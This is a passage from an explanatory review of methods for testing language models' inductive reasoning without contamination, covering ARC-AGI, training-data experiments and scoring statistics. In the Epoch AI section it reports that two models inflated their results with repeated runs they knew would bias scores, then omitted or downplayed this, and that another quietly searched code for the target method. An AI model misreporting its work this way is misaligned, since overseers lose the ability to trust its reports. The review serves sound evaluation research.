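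Such practice may still teach something general. Jhaveri and colleagues trained models to behave as if they had received the helpful prompts, and these models also did better at finding which objects set off a machine and at correcting their own mistakes in mathematics. The gains from training on reworded MuSR puzzles were narrower.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

The ARC-AGI benchmarks rely on secret test sets. François Chollet introduced the first benchmark in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the series and an annual competition. It released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. ARC-AGI-3, which followed a year later, replaced the puzzles with interactive games.

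The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes three sets of games:

| Set | Number of games | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | The foundation, which sends the games to companies' servers to test their models |
| Fully private | 55 | The foundation and a few partners, for the competition |

The semi-private set exists because testing a closed model requires sending the questions to the company that runs it, and the company could in principle keep them. Competition entries run without internet access, so the foundation can use its most closely guarded games to test them.

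### What Gemini 3's colours show

A language model receives an ARC puzzle as rows of digits, each standing for a colour. In its review of the year's results, ARC Prize (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and called 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The usual numbering for computer terminals makes 3 yellow and 6 cyan, so the model probably did not get green and magenta from a general convention.

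The foundation concluded that Gemini 3's training data contained a good deal of ARC material. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the data included any secret puzzles, because the public puzzles use the same colours, as do many programs and discussions about them. The foundation could not tell how much this material had raised the model's score, or whether Google had trained on such puzzles deliberately.

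A tester could measure part of the effect by changing which digit stands for which colour. The puzzles would be just as hard for a solver who had never seen ARC. A drop in a model's score would show that the model had been relying on the familiar numbering.

Familiarity with public puzzles can weaken a secret set even if nobody leaks it. The technical report describes how this could happen. A model writes new puzzles in the ARC style and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, most secret ones will resemble something in the training data. The generated puzzles then have much the same effect as the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data, although the model that wrote them had no access to the test.

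The foundation believes something like this has happened with its first two benchmarks, intentionally or not. Entrants in its competition do it openly. The winning team in 2025 generated artificial puzzles to train a small model and scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. Better models must account for some of that rise, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much came from practice on similar puzzles.

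### ARC-AGI-3, from 0.26% to 99.9%

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both how the game works and what counts as winning. This hidden-rule task therefore leaves more to discover than the 2-4-6 task, in which the solver knows the goal from the start.

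The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level that a model completes, the foundation calculates:

level score = (actions a typical successful person needed / actions the model needed)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as people to finish a level gets 25% for it, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total, so a model that finished just the first level of every such game, as efficiently as people, would score less than 7%. A model with a very low score may therefore still have solved some levels.

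ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the leading AI models. ARC Prize had ten people try each game and kept the game only if at least two of them finished it, so the 100% means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person solves them all.

Scores stayed low until the summer and then rose very quickly. They also came to depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. The foundation's standard harness discards a model's hidden reasoning after every move, so the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies.

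In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* objected that testing without those settings made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. One setting keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other condenses a long history so that it still fits in the model's context window. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation replied that it left out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

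By September, the foundation was reporting both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that keeps the model's reasoning. The table lists these scores with earlier ones and those the foundation released on 4 December, as Faisal reports them. The July figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

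| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

GPT-6 Astra could evidently discover the rules of nearly all these games. In a run with the adapter, it also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its lower score with the standard harness reflects trouble retaining what it had worked out. A tester who saw only the 62.7% might wrongly conclude the model was poor at induction.

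The effect of reasoning effort supports this interpretation. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. With the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with extended reasoning off and 17.5% at the low setting. The score may be higher with reasoning off because the model then does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

Which harness is fairer depends on what is being tested. The foundation argues that a truly general system should cope with the standard harness, which also treats all companies alike. But people remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter gives a closer comparison with human players. The adapter seems better for testing whether a model can find hidden rules, but the tester should also report the standard result.

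A harness can also add human knowledge. Before launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses while looking at three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Since people can study the public games and build useful strategies into a harness, scores on those games mean little. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public set in July with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program and check the program against what happens in the game. When a second model replayed a game, they kept the better score.

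The best competition entries also work by testing explicit guesses. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tries a few actions at a time and saves files listing the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. It runs offline on an open model and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard harness, but the scores come from different tests, and Frieder designed the system for these games.

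### How a secret set wears out

When ARC Prize announced the winners of its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3, it argued that because of the hidden set, "these games can't be memorized." This is true of each game as long as nobody leaks it. But a secret set can also lose its value through the scores it returns, the companies that receive it, and training on similar tasks.

Scores reveal information about a secret test set even when the questions stay hidden. Suppose a system's makers submit 100 variations of it to a secret set of 55 games, and each variation can solve half of all games of that kind. If the variations succeed and fail independently, their scores have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 55), or about 6.7 percentage points. The best of the 100 will typically score about 67%, although its true ability is 50%. Real variations tend to fail on the same games, which reduces the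 effect but does not eliminate it.

The 2026 competition received 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams, so this is a practical concern. Competitions usually address it by giving teams feedback on one set of games and ranking them on another for which they have never received scores. The winning score on the private ARC-AGI-3 set was 72.56%, a little lower than Frieder's best score on the public leaderboard. The gap could come from choosing entries by their public scores or from harder games in the private set.

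Testing closed models carries a different risk, which is that the developer could train on the games. GPT-6 Astra was tested at six reasoning settings in two harnesses, so OpenAI's servers handled the semi-private games at least a dozen times for this one model. A company can promise not to train on them, but the tester usually can't check. The tester can, however, replace the games regularly and compare a model's scores on old and new ones. If the two sets are equally hard for people and the model does much better on the old games, it has probably benefited from their earlier use.

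Replacing games does not help if a model has practised on thousands of similar ones, because the new games will also be similar. The foundation therefore designed ARC-AGI-3's private games to have little overlap with the public ones in how they work. It also used a test of novelty that others could adopt. If one program can solve two games and is no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar.

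Most property-induction tests would fail this standard. One short program solves all 96 versions of the island item, so they count as a single question. Keeping the versions secret would protect little more than their wording, because the published finding would still apply to them.

Once a whole format has become familiar, the tester needs a new one. The ARC series suggests that new formats now stay difficult for only a short time. The first version remained difficult for about five years. Competition entries passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in less than two years, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to almost 100% in about six months. Much of this speed must come from real improvement in the models, but the foundation can't tell how much practice GPT-6 Astra had on similar games because it can't inspect OpenAI's training data. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require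 inventing new ideas.

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that outsiders cannot verify results on a private test set, and that frequent changes to a test set make it hard to compare models over time. They propose replacing the text of each published question with the internal numbers that a model computes when it reads that text. A model could answer from those numbers, but a developer could not easily train on them. The numbers differ between models, so each question would need translating for every model, and they present this as a direction for research.

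A simpler compromise is to use the same small set of questions in every round of testing and publish the rest after use. The repeated questions let testers compare scores across rounds, and outsiders can check the published ones for mistakes. If scores rise much faster on the repeated questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, the repeated questions need to be replaced.

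## Using models whose training data is known or controlled

Testers can only guess what a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra was trained on. If they are free to choose the model, they can avoid this problem by adding the relevant facts during training, using a model whose training text is public, or using one whose training text ends before the finding existed.

### Teaching a model invented categories

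The island items describe the animals in the prompt, where a model can compare them almost like rows in a table. *Latent Taxonomies* put the facts in the training text instead, so the models had to learn them before the test.

They invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree, with two groups of four that each split into two pairs. Every group, from the full eight down to the pairs, has two properties that all its members share. Members of a pair therefore share six of these properties, members of different pairs in the same four share four, and members of different fours share two. The training text states only single facts, such as "bisder gruffles deakly", in 30 different sentence frames, and never mentions the groups.

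The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. The models' developers had released copies saved partway through training. The researchers resumed training from one of these copies on the original text, but for 5,000 steps they used four of the 32 passages in each batch for the invented facts, which made up roughly 2% to 4% of the text.

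To test induction, the researchers taught the models that one entity had a new property, the probe, but not whether the other member of its pair, the target, had it. They gave each of the six entities outside the pair its own control property. They then measured the probability the models assigned to the target having each property.

| Sentence | In the training text? | What its probability measures |
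|---|---|---|
| bisder chubbles bragely | Yes | Memory |
| ruper chubbles bragely | No | Induction within the pair |
| ruper chubbles rourly | No | Induction from outside the pair |

The induction advantage is the difference between the last two kinds of sentence, in log-probability:

induction advantage = average over frames of [log p(probe | target) − average over controls of log p(control | target)]

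Suppose one sentence frame gives a log probability of −3.0 for the probe and an average of −3.9 for the controls, and another gives −4.0 and −4.5. The differences are 0.9 and 0.5, so the average advantage is 0.7. Since e^0.7 is about 2, the probe is about twice as probable as a typical control. Ten of the 12 frames in the real test never occurred in the training text, so completing a familiar sentence could not explain the results.

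Both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B assigned the highest probability to the memorized fact, a lower one to the probe and the lowest to the controls. The gap between the probe and the controls disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties, so those properties caused it. Before the models were trained on the invented facts, their internal representations of the names showed no trace of the tree. Afterwards, a standard clustering method recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it from Pythia 160M.

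The models probably didn't produce this result by remembering a finding. They may have read about property induction, but nobody asked them to compare arguments, and it is hard to see how a small model could use a fact about psychology to assign "bragely" a higher probability after "ruper chubbles".

The experiment tests only similarity, though. To test diversity, a tester could teach the model one new property for both members of a pair, and another for one of those members and an entity from the other half of the tree. If similarity is the proportion of the six shared properties on which two entities match, coverage of all eight entities is 0.58 for the pair and 0.83 for the more varied evidence. A model with a diversity effect should extend the second property more readily to the remaining entities.

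### Why larger models generalized less

When every model received the same invented facts the same number of times, the induction advantage tended to be smaller in larger models. It was larger in the smallest Pythia model than in the largest, and larger in OLMo 2 1B than in OLMo 2 7B.

The researchers suggest that a large model can quickly store each fact separately, while a small one has to economize by learning what the members of a group share. In line with this, the larger Pythia models memorized the facts faster and showed less induction early in training. But each model kept the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) from its original training run, so size may not have been the only difference. A lower learning rate alone would not explain why the larger models memorized faster.

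The result also depends on the fixed amount of data. Developers normally train larger models on more text, and the researchers did not test whether more exposure would restore the advantage. Models trained on more ordinary text before the invented facts were introduced generally showed stronger induction, which is the opposite of the effect of increasing model size.

What the models learned in the experiment was fragile. Within a few hundred steps after the invented facts stopped appearing in training, the models began to lose both the facts and the induction. In early trials with sparser exposure, they failed to memorize the facts at all. Real models are rarely trained on an obscure fact in every batch for thousands of steps, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce induction, but not how often it does.

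What the models learned in training also affected how they used a prompt. The researchers trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on the shared properties only, then introduced the probe and the controls in the prompt. After a few repetitions, the models extended the probe within the pair. When the prompt suggested a different grouping from the training text, they came to follow the prompt. A tester who has trained a model on facts about dorvels and mippens therefore has to make sure the prompt doesn't suggest other groups.

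### Teaching new facts about real animals

In an earlier study, *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) also put the key facts into the models, but used real animals. They first trained BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxl to judge whether sentences such as "a cat has fur" were true. The sentences covered 521 concepts and 3,735 properties, with as many false sentences as true ones. The models were then tested on properties that did not occur in this training, and scored 0.78 or 0.79 on a measure of accuracy for which guessing would give 0.66.

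The researchers corrected the list of properties before training the models. The list came from people's descriptions of each concept, which mentioned a mouth for only 6 of 152 animals. The usual practice of treating unlisted properties as absent would have taught the models that most animals have no mouth.

In the second stage, they taught a model that one to five animals had a new property by training it until it correctly judged sentences such as "robins can dax." They then measured how probable the model found the property for other animals, and reset the model before the next trial. Over 2,400 trials each, all three models extended new properties more readily to animals in the same category, such as birds, than to animals outside it. This was true even when the model represented the outside animals' names similarly to those of the taught animals.

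The models might simply have extended the property to animals that shared many properties in the first stage of training. This overlap did predict the results, so Misra and colleagues looked at six animals for which overlap and category conflicted. Dolphins, for example, share more of the listed properties with fish than with other mammals. The models still favoured the animal's own category.

That rules out an explanation based on the researchers' own training data, but not one based on the models' earlier training data, which probably included many statements that dolphins are mammals. Some of the eight "new" properties weren't entirely new either, since "mimsy", "vorpal" and "tove" come from Lewis Carroll's poem *Jabberwocky*. In *Latent Taxonomies*, the entities, properties and groups were all invented, and the models learned them by predicting text, as they learn everything else. However,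 its tree is much simpler than real knowledge about animals, and the 2022 study is closer to how psychologists test people, with familiar categories and an unfamiliar property.

### Comparing explanations with a public corpus

If the training text is public, a tester can search it for test items. The tester can also use it to build rival explanations of the model's answers and see which predicts those answers better.

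In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested how GPT-J, a model trained on a public dataset called the Pile, forms nouns from adjectives. English can turn an adjective into a noun with *-ness*, as in *selfishness*, or *-ity*, as in *availability*. The researchers invented 200 adjectives, 50 for each of four adjective endings, and confirmed that neither the adjectives nor the resulting nouns occurred in the Pile. They then used 12 different prompts to measure which of the two nouns GPT-J assigned a higher probability.

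They fitted two simpler models to the words in the Pile. One learns rules, such as "add *-ity* after *-tive*", and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other stores examples and chooses the noun ending whose examples are more similar overall to the new word. Each came in two versions, one counting every distinct word once and the other counting every occurrence. The table shows the percentage of the time each agreed with GPT-J.

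| Adjective ending | Rules, distinct words | Rules, occurrences | Examples, distinct words | Examples, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The first two rows cannot distinguish the explanations. English almost always uses *-ity* after *-able* and *-ness* after *-ish*, so every model predicts the same answers. The predictions differ for the other endings, which are less regular. For the invented word *pepulative*, the rules give *-ity*. Among distinct words ending in *-lative*, 88 nouns use *-ity* and only 27 use *-ness*. But *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and *manipulativity* only 26 times, so the model that stores every occurrence predicts *-ness*, which matches GPT-J's answer.

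The example-based model that counts occurrences matched GPT-J's choices best on both irregular endings, but its lead over the best rule model was statistically significant only for *-ous*. It also mispredicted about three in ten of GPT-J's choices, so neither explanation is complete.

Hofmann and colleagues found further evidence in real words. They argue that if GPT-J formed *selfishness* by rule, it should not matter how often the word appears in the Pile. Yet GPT-J was more confident about common nouns than rare ones for all ten adjective endings they examined, including the most regular. They conclude that GPT-J uses no rules for these nouns. That conclusion seems too strong, because a model that had learned a rule and also remembered common words might show the same pattern.

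The method would suit property induction well. One explanation could predict a model's choices from the most similar arguments in its training text, and another could predict them from the similarity-coverage formula. Most canonical items would be as useless for comparing the two as the adjectives ending in *-ish*, because both explanations predict the published answer. The tester would need to find arguments for which the predictions differ.

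With a public corpus, the tester could also change the training data. The most direct test of whether a model depends on the published findings would be to remove every document about property induction, train the model again, and compare the two versions. The tester would need a thorough search, because filters miss reworded passages, as they did with Olmo 3, and several training runs, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. Few researchers can afford that for a large model.

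### Models trained only on old text

Another way to remove a finding from a model's training data is to use only text written before the finding was discovered. Training text that ends in 1974 can't include Rips's 1975 study or the 1990 paper on category-based induction, and text that ends in 1959 can't include accounts of the 2-4-6 task. A model trained on either could still learn a great deal about the robins, hippos and numbers that these experiments use.

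A training-data cutoff does not remove older versions of the same idea. For example, philosophers of science had recommended varied evidence long before psychologists measured the diversity effect. Non-monotonicity is a better effect to test, since a writer in 1974 would have had little reason to explain why adding a premise about orangutans to one about flies weakens an argument about bees.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much more ambitious test of this kind. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calls it the Einstein Test. A model would learn only what was known in 1911 and would then have to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A Chinese news article, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), describes a version that Hassabis proposed in February 2026. A model with only pre-1901 scientific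 knowledge would have to produce, without hints, Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect.

The two versions require different amounts of work from the model. By 1911, Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region. A model with the later cutoff could read both and would mainly have to find the mathematics that joins them, while a model with the earlier cutoff would have to find special relativity itself.

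Both are tests of induction in a broad sense, since the evidence available at the time did not guarantee either theory. But the tester knows which theory turned out to be right and can easily let this knowledge into the prompt. Asking for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity and explains Mercury's orbit would reveal which problem to work on and which facts matter, both of which Einstein had to decide without help.

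A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than the trillions of tokens that developers now use, so the model would probably be weak at everything, including the physics in its training data. A tester could learn more by testing the model on a series of smaller discoveries, after checking that it can solve problems its training data explains.

### Later text in a dated corpus

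A test like this fails if text from after the cutoff gets into the training data. A library may list a 1950 reprint of an 1890 book under 1890, even though the reprint has a modern introduction and footnotes. Website owners can edit a page without updating its date. If only one document in 10,000 has the wrong date, a corpus of 10 million documents still contains 1,000 later ones, and a physics textbook among them could supply the answer.

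Later knowledge can also enter the model after the main training. A model trained on old books continues text in the style of those books, and it needs further training to answer questions reliably. If modern people or language models write the example answers for this training, they may bring in later ideas or words. The tester can reduce this risk by taking the examples from the old text, such as questions and answers in school books.

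The tester should search the corpus for words that did not exist before the cutoff and ask the model about later events. If a model with a 1911 cutoff can name who fought in the First World War, its training data includes later text. Failing to name them doesn't rule out a small leak, because a few misdated pages about physics might not mention the war. A more useful check is to search for terms from the discovery itself and read the documents that contain them.

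Bias in the selection of old books is harder to correct. Libraries are more likely to have kept and scanned works that later readers thought important, so even a perfectly dated collection may give the ideas that succeeded a larger share than they had in what a physicist of the time would have read.

### Asking models to invent a training method

Testers can avoid the shortage of old text by testing an ordinary modern model on a discovery made after its training data ends. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for training language models, then compared the results with a method from January 2026 that neither model had seen.

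The human method, which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced, trains a model on feedback about its own attempts. If the model writes a program that crashes, for example, it recalculates how probable each token should have been, this time with the error message in its context. Training then moves the original probabilities towards the new ones. Earlier methods either used a stronger model as a teacher to give detailed feedback, or did without a teacher and gave only weak feedback, such as whether the program worked. The new method combined the advantages of both, and many of its parts were therefore available to the two models.

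Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for its method making training much slower and excluded gains outside the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported inflated results. They repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and both predicted in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them. Testers comparing inventions should therefore rerun each method instead of relying on the model's account.

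Tests of newer models then showed what happens once the answer is in the training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method. It didn't name the method in its account, but it had searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation, "SDPO". Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't match it either when the researchers gave it the paper.

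Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol cannot show how much memory helped, because Astra is also a stronger model. Comparing Fable 5 with and without the paper avoids that problem by keeping the model the same. Fable 5 failed even with the paper, which suggests that carrying out the idea was difficult, as well as thinking of it. The low scores are therefore poor evidence about inductive reasoning in particular. They also come from a single invention, and others may be easier or harder to find.

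### Carrying the results over to other models

Researchers who need to know a model's training data usually can't test the models that people use. BERT-large has 345 million parameters, GPT-J has about 6 billion and dates from 2021, and the largest model in *Latent Taxonomies* has 7 billion. None of these experiments used a model that reasons at length before answering. A model trained only on old text would differ even more from current models in what it knows and how it writes.

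Results from a small model may not hold for larger ones. *Latent Taxonomies* found that induction weakened as models grew, so testing only the 70-million-parameter Pythia would have given a misleading picture of the larger Pythia models. We also can't assume that the downward trend continues in current commercial models, which are larger but were also trained on far more text.

The results of the word-ending study are easy to overgeneralize. The University of Oxford's press release, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, names ChatGPT, but most of the evidence comes from GPT-J. The researchers also tested GPT-4, but they had to compare it with models fitted to the Pile because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of 22 human volunteers on 22 of the 50 adjectives ending in *-ive* and 20 of the 50 ending in *-ous*. Guessing would give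 about 25 for each ending, so it is impossible to tell from these results what method GPT-4 was using, or whether it had a consistent one.

Epoch AI's test used leading models, but its protection against contamination was short-lived because models trained on more recent data appeared before the researchers had finished writing up the results. Outsiders also can't inspect leading models' training data, so they have to trust the developer's cutoff date.

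Olmo 3 is a reasonable compromise for many tests, since it is fairly recent and its training data is public. A tester can also use such a model to learn what recitation looks like. For example, the tester could train one copy on many passages stating that varied evidence is stronger, and another on unrelated psychology passages of the same length. Both copies would answer the island items, including the version in which traskets eat dorvels and may have caught the substance from them. If the first copy improves on the ordinary items but its answers depend less on what traskets eat, the tester has a pattern of errors to look for in a closed model. Finding that pattern would be evidence of recitation, though a closed model could also make those errors for other reasons.

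## Controls, human comparison and scoring

Testers must also decide what counts as a good answer to a new item. They can score answers by their agreement with people's answers or with a formal account of good inference, such as logic or Bayes' rule. These standards often agree, so the choice matters most for items on which people make mistakes.

### Agreement with people or good inference

The clearest conflict between logic and human judgments is the inclusion fallacy, in which people judge a broad conclusion more probable than a narrower one it includes. Suppose a tester says that dorvels have a property and asks whether it is more likely to hold for all four island animals or for lonfers, which are one of the four. If a model correctly chooses lonfers in 20 of 24 such questions, it scores 83% when the answer key is based on logic and 17% when the key is based on the published finding.

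How closely a model agrees with people also depends on which people were tested. The participants Han and colleagues tested in 2023 did not show the fallacy in any domain. A tester who wants to compare models with people therefore needs new human answers to the same items.

The choice of answer key should depend on the purpose of the test. If the model is meant to stand in for human participants, the key should be human answers, including their mistakes. If researchers want to rely on the model's conclusions, they need a formal key, which is possible only when the prompt gives enough information to derive the answer, as the item about the K5 box does. For most property-induction items, human judgment is the only key available.

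Wu and colleagues measured agreement between models and people by running each model ten times per trial, averaging its answers, and squaring the correlation with people's average answers. This measure ignores constant differences, so a model that rates every argument 20 points higher than people do would still get a perfect score. Squaring also removes the sign, so a model whose ratings were the exact reverse of people's would get a perfect score too. A tester using this measure should also report the direction of the correlation and the average difference between the model's ratings and people's.

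Models can show the same effect as people but behave differently in other ways, so a tester who checks only for the effect could wrongly call them humanlike. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with people on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In one task, participants see a series of letters and say whether each matches the letter two places back. Both people and models were more likely to report a false match when the letter had appeared at another recent position. But models also reported matches for 33% of ordinary letters that matched nothing, compared with 7% for people.

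### Testing the skills that an item takes for granted

A model can fail a test of induction because it lacks some simpler skill. *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, from January 2026, is a good example of how to check for this. It repeats a 2002 experiment in which Susan Gelman and colleagues told children and adults that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had a new property, then asked whether one bear had it. Participants extended the property most readily after "all bears", less after "bears" (which linguists call a generic), and least after "some bears".

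Gelman's team first made sure that participants recognised the animals and understood "all" and "some". The 2026 study gave similar pretests to ten models that accept pictures as well as text. One pretest used five photographs for each of 1,222 categories. For each photograph, the model had to accept the right name and reject three wrong ones, and it passed a category only if it answered all 20 questions correctly. The best model passed 66% of categories and the worst, LLaVA-1.5, passed 15%. LLaVA-1.5 accepted the right name for all five photographs in 97.5% of categories, but it usually accepted similar wrong names too. If the pretest had asked only about right names, LLaVA-1.5 would have scored among the best.

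The other pretest asked, for example, whether all the blocks on a table are red when 12 are red and 8 are blue. Many models did badly when the blocks were all the same colour, apparently because they tended to say no. Only two of the ten models, the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, were close to perfect throughout and also did well with the photographs.

Those two models went on to the main experiment, which used 100 categories that both had passed. Like people, both were most likely to extend the property after "all", less likely after the generic, and least likely after "some". Concluding that a bear has the property because all bears have it is deduction, so the inductive part of the result is the difference between the generic "bears" and "some bears".

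The models might have been responding to particular words instead of their meaning. To check, the researchers wrote premises about "every bear", "a bear" and "certain bears" and examined how the models represented these sentences internally. In the middle layers of the larger model, "every" was close to "all", "certain" to "some", and "a bear" to "bears". This supports the view that the models responded to meaning, but the researchers did not check how the new wording affected the models' answers. A tester could do that by asking the original questions again with the new wording.

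The pretests do not show whether the models relied on memory, since both may have read about the 2002 experiment. They also leave a small, selective sample of two models from one family.

For the island items, the similarity question can serve as the pretest if the tester asks it about each of the four animals. A model that guesses among the three options has a 1 in 81 chance of getting all four questions right. People should take the same pretest, and the tester should set the pass mark before looking at any other results. Scores are worth reporting both with and without the models that failed, because users will encounter those failures too.

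### Comparing the model's drop with people's

Novel items may be harder than canonical ones even for someone who has never read a psychology paper. To correct for this, the tester gives both kinds of item to people and subtracts their drop from the model's:

remaining drop = (model's canonical score − model's novel score) − (people's canonical score − people's novel score)

Here is a hypothetical result:

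| | Canonical items | Novel items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 92% | 71% | 21 points |
| People | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Remaining drop | | | 16 points |

The remaining 16 points could come from memory of the canonical items, but also from other causes, such as trouble with invented names or with keeping track of four new animals. The version in which a dorvel is a kind of hippo measures the effect of the names, so the tester can subtract that too. People's drop may also be misleadingly small, because novel items list the properties that the animals share, whereas canonical ones depend on what each person knows about hippos and hamsters. The extra information in the novel items may offset their extra difficulty. Participants who guess throughout also reduce the average drop, because they score about the same on both kinds of item.

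The remaining drop is also subject to chance. If each of the four percentages came from 100 independent answers, the drop would have a standard error of about 7.5 points and a 95% interval from about 1 to 31 points, so the true figure could be close to zero.

The conclusion can also depend on whether the drop in accuracy is measured in percentage points or in odds. In the example, the model's odds of a right answer fall by a factor of 4.7 and people's by 1.4, so the model loses more on both measures. But if a model falls from 99% to 95% while people fall from 75% to 70%, people lose more points, while the model's odds fall by a factor of 5.2 and people's by only 1.3. Scores near 100% leave little room for differences in points, so the tester should report both measures or make the items harder.

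Hou and colleagues made a similar comparison with the Stroop task, in which participants name the colour of a word such as "red" when it appears in blue. Conflict between the word and the colour lowered people's accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5% and the models' average from 92.6% to 55.5%. The models' accuracy fell by 32 percentage points more than people's, with a 95% interval of 25 to 45. The models read a written colour label instead of seeing coloured ink and had no time limit, so the text version may account for part of the difference.

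Even if no drop in score remains between canonical and novel items, the model may still be reciting. The comparison detects only memory that helps more with canonical items than with novel ones, and remembering the published finding helps with both.

### Order, wording and repeated runs

Testers should show every pair of arguments in both orders, because GPT-3.5 is sensitive to argument order. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a similar effect in a 2024 study, where slightly reordering the answer options on MMLU moved models by up to eight places in the rankings. If a model changes its choice when the order changes, the tester can record a tie and leave that pair out of the sign test.

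The tester should also write several versions of the prompt in advance and report the results from all of them, not just the best. The effect of wording varies a lot. Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% for four wordings on MMLU, but cites other work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 points. Messing also treats a change of harness as a change of wording, and changing the harness on ARC-AGI-3 moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points.

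Repeated runs show how consistent a model is, but they do not add items. Suppose a model chooses the predicted argument in 17 of 24 pairs and gives identical answers in ten runs. Counting every answer separately gives 170 out of 240, a result that a guesser would match less than once in a billion tests. But the tester wants to draw a conclusion about arguments in general and has sampled only 24 pairs, and 17 out of 24 is not significant (p = 0.06).

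The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies his warning to claims about GPT-4. One remedy is to calculate uncertainty by resampling whole items along with all their runs, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. The 96 versions of the island item should likewise be resampled together as one item.

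Messing uses a statistical model to estimate how much error comes from each part of a test. A simplified version for one model's average score is:

variance of the score = I / N + W / V + C / (N × V) + E / (N × V × R)

N is the number of items, V the number of wordings and R the number of runs. I, W and E measure how much results vary between items, wordings and runs, respectively. C measures how much the effect of wording differs from one item to another.

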